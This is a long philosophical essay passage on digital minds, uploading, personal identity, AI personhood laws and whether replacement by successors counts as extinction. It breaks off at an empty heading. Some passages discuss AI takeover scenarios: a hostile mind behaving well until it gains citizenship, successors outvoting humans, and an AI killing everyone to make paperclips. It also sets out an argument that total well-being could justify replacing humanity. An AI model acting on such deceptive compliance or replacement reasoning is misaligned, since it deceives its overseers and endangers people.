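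The bargain would be harder to keep than to make. Before anyone knows who will hold power, a guaranteed share would appeal to both sides. Afterwards, super-beneficiaries could do more good than humans with even the last 0.01 per cent, and they would have the votes to take it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of flourishing digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and will design later minds to want the same.

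Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that there may be something wrong with engineering minds to consent. Many people would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to make the child obedient. But they see two differences between the cases. First, a child has a natural default, whereas programmers have to give a new mind some set of preferences. Second, a child engineered to be dutiful might suppress other longings, whereas a well-designed digital mind might have no such conflict.

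Yet in the 2023 paper the same two philosophers warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it. If Ana's makers designed her to approve of human privileges, her approval is a poor reason to think the privileges are fair, though it is a good reason to expect that she won't revolt.

### Whether enhanced people could outrank everyone else

Engineered people would probably remain a small minority for decades. The dispute about them is whether each would count for more than an ordinary human.

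The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that enhancement could create a status above that of persons. On a widely held view, a being has the full status of a person if it can respond to reasons and be accountable to others. Everyone above this threshold is equal, so a brilliant reasoner has no stronger right to life than an average one, just as a forty-year-old has no more votes than a nineteen-year-old. The political philosopher John Rawls compared this kind of equality to being inside a circle, where points near the centre are no more inside than points near the edge.

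Nicholas Agar disagrees. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he argued that humans have a moral reason, at least relative to their own interests, to oppose creating posthumans with greater moral status, more power and more capacity for well-being. In Hughes's summary, Agar thought that radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from ours, and that even kind ones would threaten human autonomy because they would still rule people who couldn't understand them.

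In later papers, Agar argued by induction that a moral status higher than ours is possible. A stone has no moral status, a mouse has some, and a person has more, and nothing in this series suggests that persons are at the top. We can't describe the capacity that would raise someone above us, just as a mouse can't describe what raises us above it. Many people think it is acceptable to sacrifice mice in experiments that save human lives. Agar feared that "post-persons", beings with this higher status, might likewise be justified in sacrificing us for a large enough benefit to themselves.

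Rawls's circle doesn't refute this, because there could be a second circle inside the first. But the comparison with mice has a weakness, because humans, unlike mice, could ask a post-person for a justification, understand at least part of the answer, and refuse. On the threshold view, this ability makes it wrong to sacrifice people without their consent, and they would not lose it if others became more intelligent. Post-persons might have additional rights without ordinary people having fewer.

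Some philosophers reject thresholds for moral status. Shulman and Bostrom report that Shelly Kagan thinks moral status comes in degrees because the capacities it depends on do. On this view, super-patients, beings with higher moral status than humans, could exist, but anyone who holds it has to explain why clever humans don't already have higher status than less clever ones.

Equal moral status would not guarantee equal legal freedom. In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Wikler considers whether highly intelligent people could restrict everyone else's freedom for their own protection, as courts now do for people with severe intellectual disabilities. If almost everybody could follow a 400-page mortgage contract, banks might stop offering simpler ones. People of ordinary intelligence would then need a guardian to buy a house, even though their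 own abilities had not declined.

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the health law and bioethics scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted that posthumans would probably regard ordinary humans as inferiors whom they could enslave or kill, and that ordinary humans might attack first. The three scholars proposed an international treaty against reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic changes, and argued that altering the species in these ways should count as a crime against humanity. The treaty would not have covered uploads or AI systems, and it would have stopped parents from using such changes to spare their descendants an inherited disease.

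The prediction depends on there being two distinct groups. Nick Bostrom answered in 2005 that people would more likely vary along a continuum, with no clear line between two sides. Like Hanson, he pointed out that tall and short people don't go to war with each other. Hughes, in *Beyond the human race and human racism*, expected unmodified people to divide the world into those who wanted everyone to have access to enhancement and those who sided with the corporations and governments that denied it. If public health services made enhancement widely available, many families would include both enhanced and ordinary members, and a war between the two would be hard to organise. If only the rich could buy it, and they mostly married each other, the fears behind the treaty would be more realistic.

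### Admitting successors or making them wait

Hanson argued for integrating uploads because violence is more common between groups that live apart. He thought that if politicians responded to angry voters by banning uploading, the change would be more sudden and more unequal when it came. Some country would eventually allow uploading, and computers would be cheaper by then, so the first few dozen uploads could fill almost all the jobs with billions of copies before anyone else had a chance to join them.

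If politicians had to do something, Hanson preferred a tax on uploads and copies, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out. Wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but still faster than without uploads. He thought it would be unwise to tax uploads very heavily or treat them as property, because groups treated that way have often rebelled. In a footnote he admits that, counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He does not say how high the tax could go before it risked a rebellion, and copies who could vote might abolish it long before then.

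In October 2026, James Hughes proposed a "conservative immigration policy for machines", under which the democratic state would decide whether and how AI systems with wills of their own come into being. The state would cautiously evaluate the values and behaviour of any that had genuine interests, and extend their legal status as they earned trust. Hughes has argued for more than thirty years, and still believes, that personhood should depend on sentience and consciousness, not species. But he now thinks that admission to the moral community also requires a readiness to live with others in rough equality, under moral codes that both sides can understand. He admits this position is ironic, since he supports very open human immigration. He replies that we already know what human migrants need and fear, while even the people who build machine minds admit they don't understand them.

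Hanson and Hughes are partly talking about different newcomers. An upload of a popular schoolteacher would arrive with friends, habits and a reputation, so Hughes's main reason for caution would hardly apply to her. But Hanson says in another footnote that his argument also covers AI systems capable of wanting to revolt, and he and Hughes disagree about those. Hanson thinks excluding such systems makes them hostile, while Hughes thinks that hostile ones could get in if admission is careless.

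A long record of good behaviour might prove little, because a hostile mind that wanted citizenship would have a strong reason to behave well until it got it. A policy of integration relies on friendships and shared institutions, which are difficult to sustain between humans and minds that think a thousand times faster.

Neither policy works without a rule about copying. A country can decide whether to admit each immigrant, but if it gives full citizenship to one upload, it may have 134 million more of them within seven months. A country following Hughes's advice could extend rights in stages, starting with protection from cruelty, then property rights, and finally the vote. Successors could then work, trade and make friends, which is much of what Hanson wanted, before the country had decided how to count them in elections. But the longer it took to decide, the more they would resemble the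 segregated workforce Hanson warned against.

### What the law says now

No legislature has had to deal with an upload, but several American states have passed laws on whether AI can be a legal person. A legal person can hold rights and duties of its own, as a company does when it owns a factory or goes to court. Idaho's 2022 statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, was the first. It denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

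Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy, its law excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines of any type from the definition of "person" in the state's code, and it passed 93 to 2 in one chamber and 26 to 6 in the other. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, which include candidates in Wyoming and abroad who had tried to run AI systems for public office and companies that had appointed robots as chief executives.

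Other proposals have made less progress. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action on it after 21 April. The bill's sponsor says in HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that he will look for ways to bring back some of his ideas on AI. Ohio's bill goes further than most. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid them to marry, own property or hold a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Ohio House's *House Bill 469* lists it as still in committee. Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic representative in Kentucky, announced a similar measure in September. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that it would also prevent people from using AI as a shield from criminal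 liability.

The most common argument for these laws is that a company might blame its software for an accident if the software could be a person in its own right. Pope Leo XIV raised a similar concern when he addressed AI scientists on 30 October 2026. He said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic World News, 2026, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for today's most advanced AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They think that these systems are probably not conscious, and that even if they were, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. They say the systems' swarm-like operation makes the mismatch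 worse.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) accepts the point about liability but objects to the permanence of the laws. It counts at least nine states that have introduced or passed such measures, and none of the measures has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. In a survey it cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. It proposes that such a law lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that legislators be required to reconsider it after a finding by a body such as the National Academies. Companies would remain fully liable in the meantime under either change.

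These laws would prevent the simplest version of Ana's takeover, at least if she counts as AI. They do much less to stop AI systems from gaining power through companies. Idaho's statute expressly preserves the personhood of corporations that the state already recognised. A corporation can own land and lobby for laws while an AI system makes most of its decisions. Ohio's ban on AI leadership addresses this more directly, though a company could probably comply by appointing a human director who approves whatever the software recommends.

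Utah's law on legal personhood may reach further than its sponsors intended. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids courts and other government bodies to recognise personhood in a list of things that includes AI, weather, plants and "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". Counsel Stack's *Utah Statutes* (2026) gives the definition of a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged the law in court, and its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. If biologists ever classified engineered people as a new species, Utah could not recognise them as persons, even if their parents were ordinary citizens. The list does not mention uploads, so a Utah judge ruling on one might have to decide whether it was an artificial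 intelligence, an inanimate object or the same person who had lived in the state before being uploaded.

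## Whether a person survives uploading and long self-modification

Displaced humans could live on as their own successors, but only if a person can survive uploading. A court ruling on an upload's legal identity would not settle whether they can. If a Utah judge ruled that an upload was the same person as a woman who had lived in the state, the upload could keep her savings and go on paying her mortgage. The next woman waiting to be scanned would still not know whether she would wake up in a computer or die and leave her house to a stranger with her memories.

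### What makes someone the same person

A girl in a photograph from 1960 and the grandmother she became are the same person, though they look and think quite differently. Philosophers call this numerical identity, and it doesn't depend on resemblance. Two new coins from the same mint are almost exactly alike but are still two coins. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), part of the longer paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. So an upload could resemble the original person perfectly without being that person.

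In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct psychological links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same quick temper. It comes in degrees. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A man of ninety may remember almost nothing of being ten and be barely connected to the boy he was, but he is still continuous with that boy because he has strong links to himself at eighty-nine, who had strong links to himself at eighty-eight, and so on back to ten.

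Theories of personal identity differ over what has to continue for a person to survive. On the organism view, a person is a living human animal and survives exactly as long as the animal does. *Is R2-D2 a person?*, in the London Review of Books, observes that this view is good enough for issuing passports. On the brain view, a person goes wherever their brain goes, so a patient whose brain was moved into another body would wake up in that body.

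On the psychological view, a person lasts as long as the right pattern of memories, intentions and character continues. Its supporters disagree about what has to cause the continuity. Some require the normal cause, which is the survival of enough of the brain, while others accept any reliable cause, which might include a good scanner. Other people think identity is a further fact, such as the presence of a particular soul, beyond all the physical and psychological ones.

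### Scanning, replacing and copying

The table applies these views to three kinds of uploading, assuming that the upload is conscious and that, on the psychological view, psychological continuity can have any reliable cause.

| View | Scan that destroys the brain | Gradual replacement of neurons | Scan that leaves the original alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | Death | Perhaps survival, until the body dies | The upload is someone else |
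| Brain | Death | Probably death, though it is hard to say when | The upload is someone else |
| Psychological pattern | Survival | Survival | Disputed, since both have the pattern |
| Further fact | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | At most one is the original |

If uploads feel nothing, the table hardly matters, because there would be no person in the computer who could be the original. Chalmers argues that a good enough upload would be conscious. Suppose tiny machines replace a patient's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what its neuron did. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between a rich inner life and none. If it faded gradually, she might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that roses looked as red as ever. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that her consciousness would stay intact throughout.

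Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, disputes this argument's assumption that people couldn't be so badly wrong about their own experience. He compares the patient to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies every name she forgets. If she didn't know about the assistant and it never failed, she couldn't notice that her mind was declining.

Even if uploads are conscious, there is an argument that a destructive scan kills. Chalmers sets it out using a man called Dave:

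1. If a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, the upload is not Dave.
2. If the upload is not Dave when his brain is intact, it is not Dave when the scan destroys his brain either.
3. So if the scan destroys Dave's brain, the upload is not Dave.

The first premise is natural because the man who gets up from the scanner has an obvious claim to Dave's house and friends. Someone could reject the second by holding that Dave survives as whoever continues him most closely, which would be the upload if his original brain were destroyed. But then a technician could end Dave's existence as an upload by failing to destroy that brain. Parfit (2007), in *Persons, bodies, and human beings*, sees nothing wrong with identity depending on outside facts, since whether someone is an only child depends on whether there are siblings. The comparison shows that such dependence is coherent, but it is harder to believe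 about being alive, because a man can stop being an only child without anything happening to him and presumably can't die that way.

In the opposing argument, 1 per cent of Dave's brain is replaced every month with circuits that work identically. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him. If Dave is the same person after each operation as before it, he is the same person after a hundred months, when no brain tissue remains. A critic who says that replacing one neuron can be fatal has to explain why people survive the death of neurons in ordinary life.

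Arguments of this form can fail, since plucking one hair never makes a man bald but plucking them all does. Chalmers accepts that survival might also come in degrees, in which case the operations would kill Dave slowly. He doubts this, because Dave's stream of consciousness need never break and the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years anyway.

Chalmers then speeds up the process from years to hours, minutes and seconds, and asks why replacing everything at once should be different. He thinks the best answer is that the intermediate stages carry Dave's identity from one system to the next. A ship whose owners replace its planks one by one arguably remains the same ship, whereas a replica built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to have one himself. He is reasonably confident that people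 would survive gradual uploading, and he would happily choose it.

The philosopher Susan Schneider is more pessimistic. She argues that people, like other physical things, follow a continuous path through space. When a scanner sends data to a computer across the room, no part of the patient travels there. The computer could also send the same data to a thousand other machines, so the pattern could be in many places at once, which a person can't be. Schneider and her co-author Joseph Corabi think gradual uploading that destroys the brain has the same problem as instant uploading.

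Their objection is convincing when a person is uploaded to a computer across the room. It seems weaker when the new circuits stay inside the patient's skull, because she keeps her body and nothing has to jump to another location. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber defends a similar view, that people may survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. He is responding to Wiley and Koene, who argued that gradual replacement has no such advantage.

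### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit thought that people are wrong to focus on identity in such cases. In "Reasons and Persons" (1984), he imagines that surgeons transplant each hemisphere of a patient's brain into a different body. Both people who wake up have the patient's character and seem to remember his life. They can't both be him, because they are two people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Yet the patient would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and the success of the second can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he calls relation R, and that identity usually, but not always, accompanies it.

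A scan that leaves the original alive divides a person in a similar way. In Parfit's "Branch-Line Case", a machine scans a man on Earth and makes a replica of him on Mars, but it damages his heart and he will die within days. Parfit (1987), in *A response*, holds that the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, since someone with his memories and character will live on. Most people in his position would probably be terrified, but Parfit would say they fear losing a further fact about identity that doesn't exist.

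The philosopher David Lewis agreed that relation R is what matters, but thought common sense was also right to care about identity. He regarded a person as a series of short-lived stages, each suitably related to all the others. On this account, a woman who is going to divide is already two people, who share all their stages until the division. Parfit objected that if one of them dies soon afterwards, this doesn't help her, because the person who lives on is the other one.

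Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that before the division the two have only one mind between them, so neither can wish for her own survival. They can wish that at least one of them will survive, or that both will. He illustrates the first, weaker wish with an insurance scheme from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records a customer's mind from time to time and, if she has a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Anyone who would be fairly satisfied with this policy mainly has the weaker wish, while someone who would still dread the accident probably wants something no recording could provide.

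Chalmers considers an even cheaper option, in which a superintelligent machine reconstructs a dead person from videos, writings and the testimony of friends. He says his own strategy is to write about uploading in the hope that successors will reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

Parfit's view creates a problem for people who hope to live forever by uploading. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if identity is a further fact, beyond physical and psychological continuity, since only then does personal survival matter. But people who think uploading preserves a person usually assume that identity is just a pattern. If they are right, a person could survive uploading, but by the paper's argument that survival would not matter and would be no reason to upload.

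This dilemma matters less to someone who mainly wants her projects to continue. A biologist halfway through a catalogue of beetles has a reason to want somebody with her knowledge and enthusiasm to finish it, whether or not that person is strictly her. The dilemma is worse for someone who can't bear the thought of not existing. Parfit was relieved to stop believing in the further fact. In a passage that the New Statesman reprints, he says that when he believed in it, his life had seemed "like a glass tunnel".

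### What philosophers and others say

Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view. The survey also covered a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Overall, 38 per cent of respondents called this survival and 31 per cent death. Among those who held a psychological view, 67 per cent called it survival, as did 12 per cent of those who held a biological view.

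A larger survey in 2020 included a direct question about uploading. Of roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered, 54 per cent thought that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27 per cent thought the person would survive. For the teletransporter, 40 per cent chose death and 35 per cent chose survival. Some of the difference may come from doubts that a computer could be conscious, since the teletransporter produces a living brain. Comparisons with 2009 are unreliable because the later survey covered a wider range of philosophers and left out people who skipped a question.

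People who have thought about being uploaded are more hopeful. In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 per cent of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves now. They had chosen to take a survey about freezing the dead, so they are a poor guide to public opinion.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* measured moral approval of mind uploading. Participants read a story in which nano-robots replace a researcher's neurons one by one, after which his body collapses and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants' beliefs about an afterlife and meaning in life predicted how much they approved. But the story states that he wakes up, so the results show little about whether participants would expect to wake up themselves. The story was also deliberately written without a living original,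 because one might have made readers think of two copies.

### Agar's wager against uploading

Someone deciding whether to upload has to act without knowing who is right. Agar argues that she should refuse even if she thinks uploading would probably work. His argument is a bet, loosely modelled on Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God:

1. An upload may not be conscious. If it isn't, anyone who uploads and destroys their brain is dead.
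2. If it is conscious, the person lives on with a faster and more powerful mind.
3. People who could upload could also stay biological, with medicine to keep them young and implants that leave most of the brain intact.
4. For these people, the extra benefit of uploading is small compared with the loss if it fails.
5. So it is irrational for them to upload unless they are almost certain that the upload would be conscious.

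Agar calls this "Searle's Wager" after the philosopher John Searle, who argued that computers only manipulate symbols. Searle imagined himself in a room, following an English rule book that told him which Chinese characters to write in reply to the ones he received. His replies could be perfect although he understood no Chinese. Agar expected a poll of philosophers of mind to show some hostility to Searle's argument. In the 2020 survey, 67 per cent of the philosophers who answered said that the room doesn't understand Chinese. However, only 27 per cent rejected the claim that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 39 per cent accepted it, so the survey doesn't quite show support for Searle's conclusion.

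Agar thinks that a 20 per cent chance that Searle is right, or even a smaller one, is enough to make uploading irrational. Whether that is enough depends on the fourth premise. Suppose the enhanced biological life is worth 100 units and death is worth nothing. With a 20 per cent risk of death, uploading is the better bet only if life after a successful upload would be worth more than 125. With a 1 per cent risk, it would need to be worth only slightly more than 101.

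Agar compares two lotteries to show that the extra benefit is small. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million pays for most of what they want. Similarly, modest enhancements would already give people long and healthy lives, a talent for languages and more skill at bridge, and few people have desires that only a mind the size of a galaxy could satisfy.

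He adds that uploading might remove some of the desires people have now. He suspects most parents would be as horrified to learn that they would soon stop caring about their children as to learn that they would soon be unable to protect them. If so, uploading could do more harm than good even when the operation succeeds.

Agar first presented the wager as if any chance of death above zero were enough to reject uploading. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objected that too many actions, including crossing a road, carry such a chance for the rule to guide anyone. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded this and argued instead that the risk is high enough to matter, because sensible people who know all the arguments still disagree about machine consciousness. He asks philosophers to imagine that an omniscient being offers them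 a little money if their favourite theory is true and death if it is false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that this only repeats the wager in a more general form. The thought experiment does seem to show, though, that people can argue confidently for a view they would not stake their lives on.

Levy also thinks Agar judges the benefits from the wrong starting point. Someone who has lived for 300 years with an enhanced brain may have much greater ambitions than people today, just as a billionaire may regard a million dollars as a small sum. Agar answers that people can't be motivated in advance by desires they will only acquire later. But the person making the choice would already be enhanced, so she might already have some of those desires.

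The third premise is more doubtful. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for a patient dying of cancer, who has little to lose, but he expects such patients to be rare because he thinks medicine will learn to postpone ageing indefinitely before anyone can upload a brain. Poverty could also leave people with little to lose. If competition from copies had left a translator unable to feed herself, her biological life might be worth 10 units instead of 100, and an 80 per cent chance of an upload's life worth 50 would be a good bet. The wager may therefore apply least to the people most likely to consider uploading seriously.

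Agar's wager against uploading assumes that a conscious upload would be the same person. Without that assumption, the wager is stronger for anyone with a comfortable alternative. Suppose someone thinks her upload has an 80 per cent chance of being conscious and, if it is conscious, a 60 per cent chance of being her. Her chance of survival is then 48 per cent, so the upload's life would have to be worth more than twice her biological one for uploading to be the better choice.

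### If nearly everyone uploads

Chalmers predicts that gradual uploading will convince most people that it is safe. Friends and relatives will come back from the clinic behaving as before and saying that everything seems the same. The belief that the process killed them will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". But as Agar points out, uploads would insist that they were conscious whether or not they were. They would also claim to be the original people, even if they were not, because they would have those people's memories.

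Selection could make the belief that people survive uploading almost universal. Suppose 2 billion people think uploading is survival and upload, while 6 billion think it is death and refuse. If the uploads double every year for ten years and the number of refusers stays the same, there will be about 2 trillion uploads, and 99.7 per cent of poll respondents will say that people survive uploading. The result would be the same even if every upload were a different person from the original or felt nothing.

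Humanity could therefore end by consent, with hardly anyone noticing. If uploads were unconscious, the result would be the world Bostrom describes, rich but with nobody in it. If they were conscious but were new people, billions would have died and been replaced by copies who didn't know that anyone had died. The copies might live very well, and Parfit would say that nothing important was missing, but a woman who had uploaded because she wanted to see the next century would not have seen it. Her consent would also count for much less than it seemed to, because she had expected to wake up in the computer herself and had not agreed to be replaced by a new person.

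Chalmers mentions preserving the brain as a possible hedge. Technicians might make a series of uploads from the preserved brain and eventually revive it. On the pessimistic view, only the revived patient would be the original, but she would at least have survived. The scan would have to do much less damage than today's methods do.

### Methuselah and the thousand-year upload

Suppose the optimists are right, and Ana, the upload who works as a contract lawyer, is the woman who went to the clinic. She can live for thousands of years and edit her own mind. In 1976, Lewis examined a natural version of this case, using the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years. At 150, Lewis's Methuselah has hardly any memories from before he was twenty. His opinions and character change just as thoroughly, and he learns that planning too far ahead is pointless. Although each year of his life is closely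 linked to the next, his first century and his last have almost nothing in common.

Lewis required all of a person's stages to be strongly enough related to one another, and supposed for the sake of argument that stages more than 137 years apart are not. On this view, the long-lived Methuselah is not one person. When he spends his 300th birthday alone in his room, infinitely many people are there, one for every 137-year stretch of his life that includes that day. Lewis makes this sound less strange by counting them as one person that day because they share the same stage, just as a stretch of road shared by two numbered routes counts as one road. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) argues that this way of counting can't rescue the view, which leads to further absurdities.

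Parfit, by contrast, considers Methuselah one person throughout, because he thinks only a break in the chain of psychological connections would justify saying that somebody else had taken his place. When people say that a man has become a different person, they usually just mean that he has changed. But Parfit thinks connectedness is part of what matters, and identity is not. In his view, it can be rational to care less about one's distant future because fewer of one's present "hopes or plans, loves or ideals" will survive into it.

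Ana could change faster than Methuselah. If she replaced 1 per cent of her values each year, chosen at random, she would have about 25 per cent of the original ones left after 137 years and about 0.004 per cent after a thousand. If she ran at a thousand times human speed, the 137 years would take fifty days of her biological sister's life, and by the end of them Ana could, by Lewis's measure, no longer be the same person.

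Chalmers thinks that someone who overhauls her mind one component at a time survives, as long as there is reasonable continuity at every stage. In his similar argument about Dave's neurons, each new circuit does exactly what the old tissue did, so a hundred replacements don't change how Dave thinks or what he loves. Ana's edits do accumulate, so although small steps may guarantee that she is continuous with the woman who went to the clinic, they can't keep her connected to that woman.

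Unlike Methuselah, Ana doesn't have to forget anything. After a thousand years she might still have a perfect recording of her daughter's first steps but feel nothing when she played it. Parfit counts memory, intention and character as connections but gives no formula for weighing them, so his theory doesn't settle how much of Ana is left. If she uploaded to go on looking after her daughter, keeping the memory without the love does little to achieve that.

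Ana could also save a copy of herself on her first day as an upload and restart it after a thousand years. The copy would be far more closely connected to the woman who went to the clinic than the Ana who had lived through those years would be. Bostrom and Shulman similarly observe that separate instances of an AI system may be more closely related than distant parts of one human life. If connectedness were all that mattered, Ana would do better to spend the thousand years in storage than to live them, which can't be right. People want to learn and grow, and that means losing some of what they are now.

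Much therefore depends on whether Ana's changes are moral learning or drift. If she edited out her love for her daughter to complete more contracts, the woman at the clinic lost a great deal, even on a theory that counts her and the later Ana as the same person.

Before her first edit, Ana might try to prevent this by fixing that love in place. The New Statesman raises a similar question about living wills, in which people decide on medical care for a future self who can no longer choose. Parfit suggests in a footnote that neglecting one's later selves may be morally questionable, because it would leave them "disenfranchised". Fixing her love in place could also wrong Ana's later selves, since the Ana who would have to live with it for centuries does not yet exist to object.

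## Whether replacement by successors is extinction, and whether it would be bad

Ana, the upload who works as a contract lawyer, has a sister who stayed biological. Suppose biological humans have fewer children in each generation, and after a thousand years the last one dies in a hospital run by uploads and AI systems who are fond of her. Even if Ana survived uploading, humanity may not have survived. Whether it has depends on what "humanity" and "extinction" mean, and people who agree on those meanings can still disagree about whether the outcome is bad.

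### Kinds of extinction

Torres, who wrote the history *Human Extinction*, counts at least six kinds of human extinction. Torres's *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023) defines the three that matter most here. Terminal extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Final extinction is its permanent disappearance without any successors. Normative extinction happens when humans leave successors who lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

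| What happens | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Posthumans live beside humans indefinitely | No | No | No |
| Engineered posthumans remain after humans die out | Yes | No | Only if they lack something essential |
| Machines that feel nothing remain after humans die out | Yes | No | Yes, if consciousness is essential |
| An AI system kills everyone and makes paperclips for ever | Yes | No | Yes |

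Some philosophers define humanity so broadly that the first column hardly matters. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) quotes two examples. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include the paperclip-maker. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Ana would probably qualify under this second definition, but the paperclip-maker would qualify only if it counted as a descendant and had at least comparable moral status.

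These definitions change what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines one as the end of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent loss of most of its potential. By his definition, a world of flourishing posthumans and no humans is not a catastrophe, and he has said that a world in which humans stay exactly as they are forever might be one. Someone who takes "humanity" to mean *Homo sapiens* would reach the opposite conclusion in both cases.

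In 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People with either definition of extinction could have signed it. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, concludes that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains the terms. This is too strong, because both groups want to prevent an asteroid impact that kills everyone, or an AI that turns everything into paperclips. They disagree about cases in which something worthwhile comes after us.

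### A species that changes while nobody is killed

Rueda (2022) says in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* that definitions of a species usually include shared ancestry, similar genomes and the ability to interbreed. Suppose parents everywhere accept small genetic changes in their children for 10,000 years, or about 400 generations. At every stage, people can have children with anyone of roughly their own age, and no mother gives birth to a child of another species. But someone from the last generation couldn't have children with anyone alive today. *Homo sapiens* has then disappeared permanently through what biologists call pseudoextinction, although nobody could say in which century it happened.

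*unpicking extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a taxonomist would count gradual, voluntary change into another species as extinction, but calls it "obviously not bad in any particular sense". After all, people already change their bodies with transplants, contraceptive implants and eye surgery. The post is right that nobody would have died early or lost anything against their will. But H. G. Wells's Eloi also came about gradually, and their ancestors would have been appalled by them. Even without any killing, gradual change could produce something much worse than what it replaced.

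The same post considers a group of enhanced humans who kill everyone else, and argues that the survivors would hardly be worthy successors because they would have murdered us. That seems right about the killers, but less clearly so about their descendants, who would have killed nobody. Many people alive today descend from conquerors, and that does not make their lives worth less.

A species can survive without much that anyone would want to save. Finneron-Burns describes three such cases in *‘Humanity’*. In the first, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can barely feed themselves. In the second, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In the third, every human life becomes wretched, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in all three cases, but she suspects most people would say that humanity had not. She therefore considers defining humanity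 by what humans can do and achieve, including reasoning, art, science and friendship. She points out that humanity in this sense could outlast human beings.

Her cases are good evidence that people care about more than the species, but they don't show that people care only about the abilities. A woman might stop loving her husband if he became cruel, but that doesn't mean she would be happy to swap him for a kinder stranger.

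### Dying out and being gone

Torres also distinguishes going extinct, the process, from being extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, nothing else about extinction is bad. If everyone freely decided to have no children and the species died out over 120 years, an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad about it. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications.

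On a further-loss view, the absence of humans is bad in itself or because of what it prevents. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", even though he saw nothing wrong with celibacy. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that killed 99 per cent of people, and a war that killed everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years.

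Successors could make up for much of what would be lost if humans went extinct. They could finish theories of physics that humans left incomplete and, if they were conscious, live happy lives in place of those humans would have lived. So the people who think extinction would be worst may also object least to replacement.

This has a disturbing consequence for anyone who judges outcomes only by total well-being. Suppose 500 trillion successors would each have a life 1 per cent better than the human life it replaced. The total gain would equal the well-being of 5 trillion human lives, or 625 times the number of people now alive. On this view, the gain could outweigh the violent death of everyone on Earth. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs a reason other than total well-being.

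### The case for replacement

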